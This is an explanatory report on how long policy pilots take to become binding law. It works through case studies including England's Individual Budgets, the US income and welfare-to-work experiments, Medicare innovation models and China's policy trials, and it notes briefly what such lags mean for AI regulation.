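# How long policy pilots take to inform law, and what that implies for AI

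## What is a policy pilot, and how is the delay before a law measured?

A policy pilot is a policy or rule that a government applies for a limited time to a limited set of people, places or firms to learn from it. If the results are good, the government may extend the policy to everyone, often by passing a law. The practice first took hold in the United States, where states can try out their own versions of a programme. Greenberg and Mandell (1990), in *Research Utilization in Policymaking*, estimated that American social experiments had probably cost more than a billion dollars over two decades. Britain followed later, with a sharp rise in pilots after 1997. Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review for the UK Cabinet Office, recommended running a closely monitored pilot before any full-scale new policy wherever possible.

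Years can pass between the start of such a test and the day a law takes effect. That delay matters most when the subject of the law changes quickly, as artificial intelligence does, because people may have stopped using an AI system by the time a finding about it becomes law.

### Four terms

England's Individual Budgets programme is a typical pilot. From November 2005 to December 2007, 13 local councils gave a budget, and a say in how to spend it, to people who qualified for publicly funded social care (help with daily living for older and disabled people). The budget replaced services that the council picked for them.

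In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the policy. The Individual Budgets evaluators ran one inside the pilot with nearly 1,000 people. Some received a budget at once, while a control group stayed on ordinary services for six months. If the groups are large enough, age, illness, family support and everything else that might affect the outcome should be spread about evenly between them, so the evaluators can attribute a difference in outcomes to the budget.

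In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules waived for a time. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has run one since 2016, in which firms try out new financial products on real customers.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or official decision that a court or agency can enforce. For example, section 26 of the *Care Act 2014* specifies what an English council must put in a person's care budget. A policy statement called *Putting People First* had set out much the same aim in December 2007, alongside a £520 million grant, but a council that ignored it broke no statute.

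Jowell wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for a rigorous early evaluation of a policy that is still open to change. He argued that if ministers have already settled the policy, a pilot is redundant and the government should not run one. Many official pilots do not meet this definition.

### What else pilots are for

Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, looked into why. They interviewed 31 officials, evaluators and local managers about three English health and social care programmes, including Individual Budgets, and read more than 50 policy documents. Some of the piloting was experimental, done when nobody yet knew whether the policy worked. Some was early implementation, in which the government had already decided on the policy and the pilot areas were the first to get it. Pilots also served as demonstrations, in which capable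 areas showed others how to do it, and as a way of working out how to run a policy that was not yet fully developed. All three programmes had more than one of these purposes.

Individual Budgets began as an experiment. Less than a year in, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, took office and became convinced of the idea, and in October 2006 he announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The trial continued, so council staff had to prepare to offer budgets to everybody while explaining to people in the control group why they could not have one yet.

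The other two programmes also had confused aims. In the Whole System Demonstrators, the Department of Health ran a randomised trial with more than 6,000 participants to find out whether monitoring patients remotely at home was beneficial. It also paid for a network that encouraged local health bodies to consider buying the equipment. The Partnerships for Older People Projects funded over 600 different local schemes so that officials could learn from the variety. Officials later decided they wanted to know whether the programme as a whole worked, but by then it was too late to select control groups, so the evaluators had to construct a comparison from a national household survey.

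Three programmes from one department under one government cannot show how common this is. But Ettelt and colleagues chose them from among the most rigorously evaluated pilots, and pilots with weaker evaluations seem unlikely to have focused more strictly on learning.

Governments also use pilots to put off a decision. Jowell calls this the "long grass" mechanism, in which ministers defer something controversial in the hope that money or political will turns up, or that the problem goes away. Philip Davies, who had worked on Jowell's review, summed it up as advising a politician with an unwanted problem to "do a pilot", according to the Policy Innovation Research Unit's *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), the record of a London seminar. Greenberg and Mandell suggest a more favourable version, in which an experiment keeps alive an idea that does not yet have enough support to pass.

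In some cases, the delay is a poor guide to how fast evidence turns into law. If ministers decided before the pilot began, the law may follow the results very quickly, or even come before them. A pilot meant to bury an issue may lead to no law at all.

### From authorisation to entry into force

A pilot often needs legal authority before it can start. Jowell notes that getting this authority causes delay for British departments, although the officials he consulted did not describe it as a major problem. Practical preparations also take time. The Individual Budgets councils had to invent a way to turn a person's needs into a sum of money, which held up the evaluation.

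The evaluators then follow the participants, analyse the data and publish a main result. The pilot length is the time from the first participant to that publication.

Next the government has to decide whether to adopt the policy. If the policy needs a statute, a department drafts a bill and the legislature debates and passes it. In the UK the bill becomes an act at Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. Sometimes the route is shorter because the legislature has already given an agency delegated authority, the power to make or change binding rules without a new statute. Either way, the decision lag is the time from the main result to the adoption of the binding rule.

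An adopted rule may still not apply. The UK Parliament explains that an act can come into force on the day of Royal Assent, on a date written into the act, or on a date that a minister picks later. According to Erskine May's *Commencement*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, an act that is silent on the matter takes effect on Royal Assent. The wait between adoption and application is the commencement lag. Adding the pieces gives:

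total lag = pilot length + decision lag + commencement lag

The Individual Budgets pilot opened in November 2005, according to the University of York's *The national evaluation of the Individual Budgets pilot programme* (2008), and that month can stand in for the date of the first participant. The main result came out on 21 October 2008, the date of the University of York's *Individual budgets ‘can provide better care’* (2008). The *Care Act 2014 Explanatory Notes* record Royal Assent on 14 May 2014 and leave the starting day to a ministerial order. The core of section 26 came into force on 1 April 2015.

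| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot opens in 13 councils | November 2005 | |
| Main result published | 21 October 2008 | 2.9 years (pilot length) |
| Care Act adopted | 14 May 2014 | 5.6 years (decision lag) |
| Section 26 in force | 1 April 2015 | 0.9 years (commencement lag) |
| Total lag | | 9.4 years |

More than half of the total delay came after the evidence was available and before Parliament acted. The dates establish only the order of events, though. Councils were using personal budgets well before 2014, and in 2010 the Audit Commission, then the public spending watchdog for local government, was already investigating how they managed the money. Parliament also enacted a narrower policy than the one piloted. Individual Budgets were supposed to merge several streams of public money into one sum, but councils made little progress in overcoming the legal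 barriers. Under the Act, a personal budget is a statement of what someone's care costs and who pays, and the council may include other public funds in it.

### Three ways a result can count

A pilot may have influenced the law that follows it a great deal or not at all. Greenberg and Mandell, adapting Whiteman's earlier scheme, distinguish three uses of a pilot's results. In substantive use, lawmakers form their position from the results. In elaborative use, lawmakers use the results to adjust the details of a policy they have already chosen on other grounds. In strategic use, people cite the results to argue for a position they already hold.

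Their clearest case is a set of nine American trials from the 1980s of job search, training and compulsory work programmes for people on welfare. The results were modest but consistently positive: earnings rose, and welfare receipt usually fell. In 1988 Congress passed the Family Support Act, which required states to run programmes of this kind, but the bill's main features were in place before the findings arrived. Baum, who worked on the draft for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, recalled using the findings to modify some provisions and then as "powerful ammunition" against critics from both sides. On other points they made little difference. An amendment requiring 16 hours of community work from two-parent families passed because, in Baum's account, the key players had already made up their minds.

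Greenberg and Mandell ask what would have happened had the findings come out the other way, because they do not think anyone can establish what would have happened without the trials. They find it plausible that the Family Support Act's work programmes would then have failed in Congress, so the argument probably changed the outcome even though it did not shape the plan. They conclude that the negative income tax experiments, which had earlier tested a guaranteed minimum income, did not determine whether the related bills passed. Much of this rests on the recollections of insiders, who may overrate or underrate the research they used.

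Individual Budgets fits the elaborative type best, because the minister had announced the policy two years before the result. The University of York's *The IBSEN project*, an account of the evaluation and its influence, reports that the Department of Health commissioned good practice guidance in response to the findings, and that the experience shaped the department's later pilot of personal budgets in health care.

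The meaning of the decision lag depends on how people use the result. If the result decides the matter, the lag is roughly the time lawmakers took to act on the evidence, but if advocates use it to argue their case, the lag depends on when they get a political opportunity. For the welfare trials, that opportunity owed a good deal to the 1986 elections, which nobody planning a trial in 1982 could have counted on to give Democrats control of the Senate and Moynihan control of a key subcommittee.

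### Why averages mislead

Suppose a government runs ten pilots. Four become law, after 3, 4, 6 and 9 years, and six never do. A fair summary is that 10% became law within three years, 20% within four, 30% within six and 40% within nine. The whole group has no median time to law, because fewer than half became law. The mean for the four successes is (3 + 4 + 6 + 9) ÷ 4 = 5.5 years, but someone starting an eleventh pilot who relied on that number would be badly misled, because the most likely outcome is that no law follows.

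The error is easy to make when researchers start from existing laws and trace them back to their pilots, because they find only the pilots that led to laws.

The measured delay also depends on when the researcher looks. If all ten pilots start together and a researcher looks five years later, only the laws that took 3 and 4 years will have passed, and their mean delay is 3.5 years. Four years after that, the same calculation for the same pilots gives 5.5 years. A group of recent pilots will therefore tend to look faster than an older group. Pilots recorded as never leading to a law often just haven't led to one yet, so researchers have to report how long they waited.

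A real example comes from medical research, where people have studied such delays for longer. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on the time from research to practice. One, by Stern and Simes, followed studies at an Australian hospital from ethical approval to first publication. For studies with negative or inconclusive results, the upper end of the range is infinity because some were still unpublished when the survey closed, more than a decade after approval. An average over only the published studies would have left these out.

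### Where the clock starts

The title of that review refers to a widely repeated claim in medicine that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Three studies arrived at that number, but they timed different things. Balas and Boren added up estimates for successive stages from original research to clinical use. Grant and colleagues traced papers on the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, and the time ranged from 13 to 21 years depending on the treatment. Wratschko measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, for which the table compiled by Morris and colleagues gives an average of 12 years and a maximum of 17. Morris and colleagues also found that properly accounting for one component would raise Balas and Boren's figure to as much as 23 years.

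Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) ran into the same problem in the seven case studies in *How long does biomedical research take?* They concluded that any choice of starting point is to some extent arbitrary but has a major effect on the total. The total also depends on the end point. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television 26 years after the first evidence linking smoking to ill health, but took 54 years to reach a widespread advertising ban. Stages can also overlap. In the case study on screening for swollen arteries, an early study ran from 1984 to 1991, but the next trial began in 1989, so they counted five years for that stage instead of seven.

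The lag for Individual Budgets depends just as much on the dates chosen. Counting from April 2006, when the evaluation began, cuts the total lag from 9.4 years to 9.0, and counting from the published result cuts it to 6.4. Six of the 13 councils had already tried individual budgets with a few people with learning disabilities under an earlier scheme, and one could reasonably start there and get a longer figure. Changing the end date makes the biggest difference. If the minister's announcement of October 2006 counts as adoption, the government adopted the policy within a year of the pilot's opening, and the decision lag is minus two years.

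## What became of the income experiments?

Between 1968 and 1980 the United States and Canada ran five experiments with a guaranteed income for poor families. Neither country then guaranteed an income to families of working age. In the 1980s American states ran cheaper trials of welfare-to-work programs, and Congress passed a law along those lines, the Family Support Act of 1988. Researchers assigned people at random in both series, so the basic method can't explain much of the difference. The timing of the results and the strength of people's existing views explain more of it.

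### How a negative income tax works

All five income experiments tested a negative income tax. A family with no earnings receives a fixed sum, called the guarantee, and loses part of it as it earns. If G is the guarantee, t the rate at which the payment falls and E the family's earnings, then

payment = G − t × E

The payment reaches zero when a family's earnings equal the guarantee divided by the rate at which the payment falls as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $4,000 a year and a rate of 50%, a family that earns $3,000 receives $2,500 and has $5,500 to live on. Payments stop at earnings of $8,000.

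Many economists in the 1960s preferred a negative income tax to the existing welfare system, a mixture of cash and other benefits whose value varied from state to state. The main cash programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), treated single parents better than couples, so a poor family often received more if the father left. A negative income tax would narrow that gap, and its supporters expected more marriages to last.

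The worry was that people would work less, because the payments would let them afford to and they would keep only 50 cents of each extra dollar they earned. Lowering the rate to 25% would let them keep 75 cents, but payments in the example would then reach families earning up to $16,000, and the newly eligible families would also have some reason to cut their hours. Nobody knew how large these effects were, and the experiments were meant to measure them.

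### What the researchers found about work

Widerquist, in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*, gives these dates and sample sizes:

| Experiment | Years | Sample at start | Sample at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–1972 | 1,216 | 983 |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1970–1972 | 809 | 729 |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970–1976, a few families to 1980 | 4,800 | not given |
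| Gary, Indiana | 1971–1974 | 1,799 | 967 |
| Manitoba | 1975–1978 | 1,300 | not given |

Other accounts give slightly different figures. Munnell, in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, an overview of a 1986 conference on the four American experiments, counts 1,357 households in New Jersey. Nearly half the Gary sample dropped out, and the families who stayed may have differed from those who left.

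In every experiment people on the payments worked less than the control group. Widerquist sets out the main estimates, including averages across the American experiments by the economists Robins and Burtless and a later analysis of Manitoba by Hum and Simpson. The figures show the change in hours worked per year:

| Group | Robins, four US experiments | Burtless, four US experiments | Hum and Simpson, Manitoba |
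|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | −5% (89 hours) | −7% (119 hours) | −1% (17 hours) |
| Wives | −21% (117 hours) | −17% (93 hours) | −3% (15 hours) |
| Single mothers | −13% (123 hours) | −7% (79 hours) | −17% (133 hours) |

In the American experiments, husbands reduced their work by an average of two or three full-time weeks a year. Few of them left the labour market. Most of the drop came from people who lost a job and took longer to find the next one.

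These numbers could be too high or too low. Some recipients probably hid earnings to get a larger payment, which would make the drop in work look bigger than it was. But a family that knows the money will stop in three years has less reason to change its habits than one that expects it for life. The samples came mostly from people near the poverty line, who had the most to gain from the payments. In one simulation that Widerquist cites, work fell by 1.6% nationally, compared with 4.5% in Gary.

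Supporters and opponents could both quote the experiments accurately, because the effect on work looked small or large depending on the comparison. It was smaller than most earlier studies had predicted. But Munnell reports Burtless's calculation that lower earnings would cancel 40% to 58% of the extra money paid to two-parent families, and 16% to 20% of the extra money paid to single mothers.

### The disputed finding on divorce

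The most damaging result concerned marriage. In Seattle and Denver, Groeneveld, Hannan and Tuma found that black and white couples on the payments broke up at a rate 40% to 60% higher than couples in the control group. Supporters of the policy had expected the opposite. The least generous plans, which paid about as much as AFDC or less, had the largest effect, and the most generous had none. That is hard to explain if the cause was, as seems obvious, that the money let unhappy wives leave.

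The economist Glen Cain reanalysed the data for the 1986 conference. He reproduced the original result, then changed the analysis. He left out couples without children, because Congress would presumably have excluded them from a real programme. He separated families who received only money from those who also received job training, and he used all five years of the longer plans, whereas the original analysis had concentrated on the first three. The effects became small and inconsistent. The only statistically significant one was for black couples who received both money and training.

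Tuma replied that Cain's estimates still showed break-ups rising by 17% among white couples and 31% among black couples, and that he had made statistical significance almost impossible to reach by splitting the sample. She had a point, since a small sample can hide a real effect, but it can't establish one either. In Manitoba, the divorce rate was lower among families receiving the payments. The fairest reading is that nobody knows whether a negative income tax breaks up marriages, and that the original estimate was much too firm. Greenberg and Mandell note that Cain's reanalysis appeared in a journal in 1990, two decades after the experiment began.

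### Two presidents and the wrong calendar

President Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan in 1969, a year after the New Jersey experiment began. It would have guaranteed families $1,600 a year and withdrawn 50 cents for each dollar they earned. Members of Congress pressed the Office of Economic Opportunity, the anti-poverty agency behind the experiment, to say whether people would stop working. Early in 1970 the agency released preliminary figures that showed no drop in work and perhaps a slight rise. The General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, called them premature, and researchers with fuller New Jersey data later estimated that wives' hours had in fact fallen by 20%.

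The House passed the plan in 1970. It passed the plan again on 22 June 1971, by 288 votes to 132, as part of a large social security bill called H.R. 1 (Ball, 1973, *Social Security Amendments of 1972*). The same day, members voted 234 to 187 against cutting the family plan from the bill (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 99*).

The plan never came to a vote on the Senate floor, but senators did vote on what to put in its place. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Social Security Amendments of 1972* (1972), a summary for the negotiators from the two houses, the Senate's version of the bill replaced the family plan with tests of three rival schemes: the House's plan, a work programme that the committee favoured, and a third plan from a senator's amendment. Each test would last between 24 and 48 months, and officials would then recommend legislation. By this time the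 New Jersey experiment had just ended and the government had two others under way. The Senate's tests would have added evidence on the committee's work programme, which the experiments did not cover. Still, the proposal looks a lot like Jowell's "long grass", with a new pilot in place of a decision.

Nixon signed H.R. 1 on 30 October 1972 without the family plan or the tests. The act did create a guaranteed minimum income for old, blind or disabled people, starting in January 1974. Congress adopted it without waiting for an experiment. Few voters expected those groups to work, so the question the experiments were designed to answer, whether a guaranteed income would make people work less, hardly arose.

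President Carter tried again in 1977 with the Program for Better Jobs and Income, which combined income payments with public jobs. This time the results of all four American experiments were available while Congress considered the plan. Widerquist's *Public Reaction to the Basic Income Guarantee Experiments in the 1970s* describes how the press reduced dozens of technical reports to two claims, that the payments cut work and broke up families. Senator Moynihan, who had helped design Nixon's plan, wrote of a guaranteed income that "seemingly it is calamitous" and put the rise in family break-up at 70%, more than the researchers had reported. The plan never reached the floor of either chamber.

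Greenberg and Mandell doubt that the findings killed Carter's plan. Many people objected on principle to paying adults who could work, states with low benefits did not want to raise them, and the cost was a widespread concern. The roll call of June 1971 supports their view. Al Ullman of Oregon, who later chaired the House committee responsible for welfare, moved that day to strike out the family plan. Elmore's *A Political Scientist's View of the Income Maintenance Experiments* lists Ullman's aversion to the negative income tax among the obstacles to Carter's plan. Ullman had taken his position well before the Seattle-Denver results appeared.

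Elmore counts five occasions between 1965 and 1977 when a form of negative income tax came before a president or Congress. In the published record, the experimental results explicitly entered the debate only twice, through the premature figures of 1970 and Moynihan's speech on divorce in 1978. Elmore blames timing, since researchers needed close to 20 years to run the experiments, analyse them and check each other's work, while presidents worked to elections and annual budgets. (French ministers later had the same problem with the RSA, an income top-up that they made national before its trial was over.) Robert Reischauer, replying to Elmore, thought this understated the influence of the findings, since officials had discussed them at dozens of planning meetings and used them in designing Carter's plan.

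One accounting method used in the experiments did become general policy. Staff had asked families to report their income every month and had based each payment on what the family had actually earned in an earlier period. Officials tested this method in further experiments, found that it saved money, and adopted it nationwide within the existing welfare system.

### The work programmes of the 1980s

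The next series of experiments grew out of the disappointing outcome of Supported Work, a programme that offered a year of paid, structured work to people who struggled to find jobs. A new research organisation, the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC), began a randomised trial of the programme in 1975. Gueron (2015), in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, reports that about two years after people entered the trial, 49% of the mothers on welfare in the programme had a job, against 41% of the control group. The programme made no significant difference for former prisoners, former addicts or young school dropouts. MDRC published the results in 1980, Ronald Reagan won the election that year, and federal interest ended. Gueron, MDRC's research director and later its president, concluded that the project had failed partly because no state felt it owned the programme.

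After a 1981 law let states design their own work requirements for people on welfare, MDRC changed its approach and offered to evaluate what the states had chosen to do anyway. It spent two years trying to recruit more than 30 states, and eight agreed. The evaluators randomly assigned 28,500 people inside ordinary welfare offices and measured the outcomes from existing government records, which cost far less than interviewing everyone.

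In San Diego, one of the first sites, the programme began in October 1982 and the final report appeared in February 1986, a pilot length of 3.3 years. Reagan signed the Family Support Act on 13 October 1988, a decision lag of 2.7 years. States had until October 1990 to start the new work programme, so the commencement lag was two years and the total lag was eight. That is shorter than the 9.4 years for Individual Budgets in England, although in both cases politicians had settled the policy's outline before the main result came out.

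The findings mattered anyway because many members of Congress had no fixed opinion on whether such programmes worked at all. It also helped that ordinary staff in ordinary offices had produced the gains. Greenberg and Mandell attribute some of the findings' credibility to a lack of scrutiny. Four teams had analysed the income experiments with different methods, and outside economists had reanalysed the data for years. By contrast, MDRC evaluated all the work programmes in the series with one method, and its president explained the results to nearly everyone. MDRC did not have to share its data, and nobody had reanalysed them by the time Congress voted in 1988. The evidence was probably sound, given the simple design and large samples, but Congress could not have known whether it would withstand the scrutiny that the Seattle-Denver results received.

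Lawmakers also drew opposite lessons from similar results. According to Gueron, the modest gains helped win more money for work programmes in a 1988 act. By 1996 the welfare rolls had grown, and some politicians took the programmes' limited success as proof that harsher measures were needed. That year Congress abolished AFDC and imposed much stricter work rules. Central parts of both laws went well beyond what researchers had tested. The 1988 act, for instance, heavily emphasised basic education, but a later trial in California suggested that programmes did better when they pushed people to find a job quickly.

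### Ideology, interests and information

Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, argued that a politician's position results from ideology, interests and information. Ideology covers values and political orientation, and interests are mainly self-interest. Information is the politician's sense of how things stand and why, and research is only one source of it, alongside experience, news reports and lobbyists. Weiss predicted that the more closely ideology, interests and the other sources of information agree, the less research will change anybody's mind.

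Greenberg and Mandell apply this to both series of experiments. Opponents of the negative income tax disliked it on principle, feared its cost and believed that it would discourage work. Because all three reasons led them to oppose it, better results would have changed few of their minds. Many politicians liked the idea of work programmes but doubted that they could succeed, so evidence could influence them. Even on work programmes, evidence had little influence where views were firm. Baum, Moynihan's aide, named the act's minimum participation rates, which required states to have at least 20% of eligible people in their programmes by 1995, as another point on which the findings had very little effect.

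The framework fits, but two series are a weak test, and the reasoning may be circular because knowing that the income plans failed makes it easy to describe the opposition as solid. It looked less solid in 1970, when the House passed the plan and economists on the left and right supported it. Moynihan is also an awkward case. He had backed a guaranteed income for a decade, seems to have changed his mind because of the divorce finding, and later sponsored the Family Support Act. Greenberg and Mandell accept that the experiments may have changed some supporters' minds in this way, but they give more weight to repeated defeats in Congress, the growing deficit and Reagan's election.

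### The new wave

Interest in guaranteed incomes returned in the 2010s. From January 2017 to December 2018, Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who kept the money if they found work. Kela, the national benefits agency, published the final results in May 2020. Recipients had worked about six days more than the control group over a year and reported better wellbeing. The government had changed the rules for unemployment benefit halfway through the experiment, which made the comparison less clear. It had also decided in 2018, two years before the final results, not to extend the experiment, and no basic income law followed.

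Ireland went further with a much narrower scheme. From 2022 its Basic Income for the Arts paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers chosen by lottery. A cost-benefit analysis that the government published in September 2025 estimated a return of €1.39 for every euro spent. About a month later, in its October budget, the government provided for a successor scheme to start in 2026. Weiss's framework would have predicted easy adoption, because the sums were small and few people's interests were at stake. The successor still covers only one occupation, so it is little evidence of whether Ireland would pay a basic income to everyone.

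OpenResearch, a nonprofit, ran the largest recent American trial without government backing. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. It reported in July 2024 that those on the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group, and that their employment rate was two percentage points lower. These effects are roughly similar in size to those found in the 1970s experiments.

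| Test | Start | Main result | Rule adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle-Denver | October 1970 | 1976 (final report 1983) | None | |
| San Diego work programme | October 1982 | February 1986 | October 1988 | October 1990 |
| Finland | January 2017 | May 2020 | None | |
| Ireland, arts | 2022 | September 2025 | October 2025 (budget) | Planned for 2026 |
| OpenResearch | November 2020 | July 2024 | None | |

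American cities and counties have run dozens of smaller pilots. Stockton, California, paid 125 residents $500 a month from February 2019, and the evaluators reported in 2021 that full-time employment had risen faster among recipients than in the control group. Other mayors copied the pilot, but legislators in Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota banned local guaranteed income programmes in 2023 and 2024. The Texas Supreme Court blocked Harris County's programme in 2024 before the county could make a payment. Cook County, Illinois, which had paid 3,250 households $500 a month for two years, put money for a permanent programme into its 2026 budget.

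## How many pilots become permanent policy, and after how long?

Individual Budgets and the income experiments are poor guides to what usually happens, because researchers tend to write about pilots that caused an argument. Estimating an adoption rate, the share of pilots that became general policy, takes a full list of the pilots in some group, including those that officials quietly dropped. Few such lists exist. Three of the best cover payment experiments in American public health insurance, regional policy experiments in China, and trials of official letters and emails in American cities. (Counts also exist for South Korea's regulatory sandboxes, which a later section covers.)

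### Four of 70 in Medicare and Medicaid

In 2010 Congress created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation to find cheaper or better ways of paying for care under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, found that the center had tested 70 pilots, which it calls models, by January 2025. By then CMS, the agency that runs both programmes, had expanded four of them.

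| Model | What it tested | Testing began | National version began | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer Accountable Care Organization | Groups of doctors and hospitals share in savings and losses on their patients' care | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Diabetes Prevention Program | Coaching on diet and exercise for people at high risk of diabetes | 2012 | 2018 | 6 |
| Ambulance prior authorisation | Approval before Medicare pays for repeated non-emergency trips | 2014 | 2020 | 6 |
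| Home health purchasing | Payments to home health agencies that vary with the quality of care | 2016 | 2022 | 6 |

The median wait was six years, or 6.5 using other reasonable dates. According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023), the diabetes pilot started in 2013, the ambulance rule covered the whole country by August 2022, and home health agencies' payments were not due to change until 2025. Those dates give waits of 3, 5, 8 and 9 years. These figures all exclude the time the center needs to build a test and recruit participants, which it estimates at 18 to 36 months.

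The adoption rate also depends on which of the 70 models are counted. Twenty-four were still running in January 2025, including the national versions of the diabetes and home health models, which GAO lists separately from the original tests. CMS expanded four (9%) of the 46 models that had finished.

CMS can expand a model by regulation, without a new act of Congress, but the health secretary must expect the expansion either to cut spending without harming quality or to improve quality without raising spending. The secretary must also find that it would not limit anyone's benefits, and the chief actuary of CMS must certify that it would not increase net spending. Staff in the actuary's office told GAO that they certify a model if they see a 90% to 95% likelihood that it would reduce federal spending. That is stricter than the statute, which would allow a model that breaks even. CMS has never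 expanded a model mainly because it improved care, although the law allows this.

CBO reviewed 49 models that began in the center's first decade and had published evaluations, and only six had produced statistically significant savings. CMS expanded four of those six, so the low adoption rate has more to do with disappointing results than with officials ignoring good ones. Some of the disappointing results come from how the center runs its tests. Most models are voluntary, so the center has to offer generous payments to attract hospitals and doctors, which reduces any savings. Those who join tend to expect a profit, and they often leave when they face a loss. Among 18 finished models, the share of participants who dropped out ranged from zero to 78%.

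CBO's 2010 method would project net savings of $77.5 billion from the center between 2021 and 2030. CBO now expects a net cost of $1.3 billion over that period, largely because it has lowered its estimate of how often the center will find and expand a model that saves money.

Counting only formal expansions understates the center's influence. One of the two money-saving models that CMS never certified gave small and rural groups of doctors an advance to hire staff and buy equipment. CMS added such advances to a permanent Medicare programme in 2023, eight years after the test began. Even the Pioneer model counts as an expansion only because CMS wrote parts of it into an existing programme. The center also revises models and tests them again, as it had done with nine of the 24 running in January 2025. It began testing a single "bundled" payment for a whole episode of care in 2013 and launched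 a revised version in 2018, but by January 2025 CMS had expanded neither.

### The diabetes programme, stage by stage

The diabetes model had unusually good evidence behind it before the pilot began. A randomised trial between 1996 and 2001 found that intensive coaching cut new cases of diabetes by 58% compared with a placebo over about three years. The center then paid the YMCA, a community charity with gyms across the country, $11.9 million to offer a cheaper version to people on Medicare.

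| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First participant | 15 February 2013 | |
| Evaluation published | 23 March 2016 | 3.1 years (pilot length) |
| First final rule | 2 November 2016 | 0.6 years (decision lag) |
| Second final rule | 2 November 2017 | 1.0 year |
| Medicare begins to pay | 1 April 2018 | 0.4 years |
| Total lag | | 5.1 years |

GAO's six years start in 2012, so up to a year passed before anyone attended a session. The decision lag was about a ninth of the 5.6 years for Individual Budgets, partly because Congress had already given CMS the power to decide. The commencement lag, the last two steps together, was much longer, at 1.4 years. CMS's *Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program (MDPP) Expanded Model* (2016) explains that the first rule defined the benefit and who could have it but left payment to another round of rulemaking. Medicare had never paid this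 kind of supplier, which could be a gym or a community group, so CMS had to write coach standards, billing codes and a new application form. It then moved the start from January to April 2018 to give suppliers time to enrol, according to CMS's *Proposed Policies for the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program Expanded Model* (2017).

The programme also changed after the actuary first certified it. The certified benefit could last for life as long as people kept the weight off, but the final version lasted two years. CMS therefore needed a new certification. Spitalnic (2017) gave it in *Recertification of the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program Expansion*, the day before CMS issued the second rule.

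The original certification was a close call. The evaluators estimated savings of $2,650 per person over the first 15 months, but they had no randomised control group. *Certification of Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program* (Spitalnic, 2016) noted that 38% of participants had a diabetes diagnosis at some point, which should have ruled them out, and that removing them roughly halved the savings. Spitalnic's model of lifetime costs showed a small net cost to Medicare, mainly because participants might live longer and need more care. But a CMS memo dated 25 days before the certification, *Actuarial Certification of Prevention Models* (Conway, 2016), had set out a policy of not counting the costs of longer lives. The policy is easy to defend, since a prevention programme shouldn't fail for keeping people alive, but it did more to get the programme certified than anything the pilot found.

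Only 9,015 people had enrolled in the national programme after six years, out of some 16 million who CMS estimated were eligible (Clark, 2025, *Enrollment in Medicare's Diabetes Prevention Program Has Been 'Pathetic'*). The pilot had recruited 6,874 in about two years. CBO found no evidence that the national programme had saved money, and RTI International, which evaluated it for CMS, said there were too few participants to tell whether it prevented diabetes.

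In 2017 CMS refused to pay for courses delivered entirely online, on the grounds that the pilot had not tested them. In the summer of 2025 it proposed allowing online courses without a live coach (CMS, *Proposed Changes Expand Reach of the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program*, 2025), and its instructions to suppliers covered them by February 2026. Sticking to the tested version was sensible, but it meant waiting more than eight years for a fairly obvious change.

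### China's experiments

Since the 1980s, Chinese ministries have routinely tried out policies in selected provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to apply them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents that used the official terms for these trials and identified 633 experiments between 1980 and 2020. They counted an experiment as successful if a central government document extended the policy to the whole country, and 53.9% succeeded. Experiments lasted 2.25 years on average before the policy either went national or stopped spreading. The peer-reviewed version, Wang and Yang (2025), reaches the same main conclusions about how the experiments work.

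The 2.25-year figure includes failed experiments, so it does not measure time to adoption. The end of a failed experiment is also hard to date, because officials rarely cancel one outright. Successful policies could take far longer. A reform that made it easier to start a firm began in 2015 and went national in 2018, but carbon emissions trading took from 2011 to 2021.

The success rate depends heavily on where the count begins. Wang and Yang could include an experiment only once a central ministry had endorsed it. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) started earlier, tracing policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. It found that local governments had originated about 80% of the ideas, and that nearly a quarter of those local ideas became national pilots or directives.

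Some of the experiments were also hardly experiments. In 31% of them the government had published a timetable for national roll-out before the trial began, which Ettelt and colleagues would call early implementation. Of these, 62% became national policy, against 36% of the rest. (Those two figures imply an overall rate of about 44%, well short of 54%. The gap would make sense if they treat the 104 or so experiments still under way as failures.)

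A larger worry is that the experiments made the policies look better than they were. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates many of them, wants test sites to be representative. Yet in 81% of experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out, and in about half of all experiments the sites differed from other places by more than chance would explain. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were more likely to be promoted, so ambitious ones had a reason to volunteer. Ministries also favoured some provinces, assigning 29% more experiments to a province where a new minister had previously worked.

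Local governments also put extra effort into the experiments, raising spending in the relevant part of the budget by about 5%. Wang and Yang found no such increase in other places when the policy went national.

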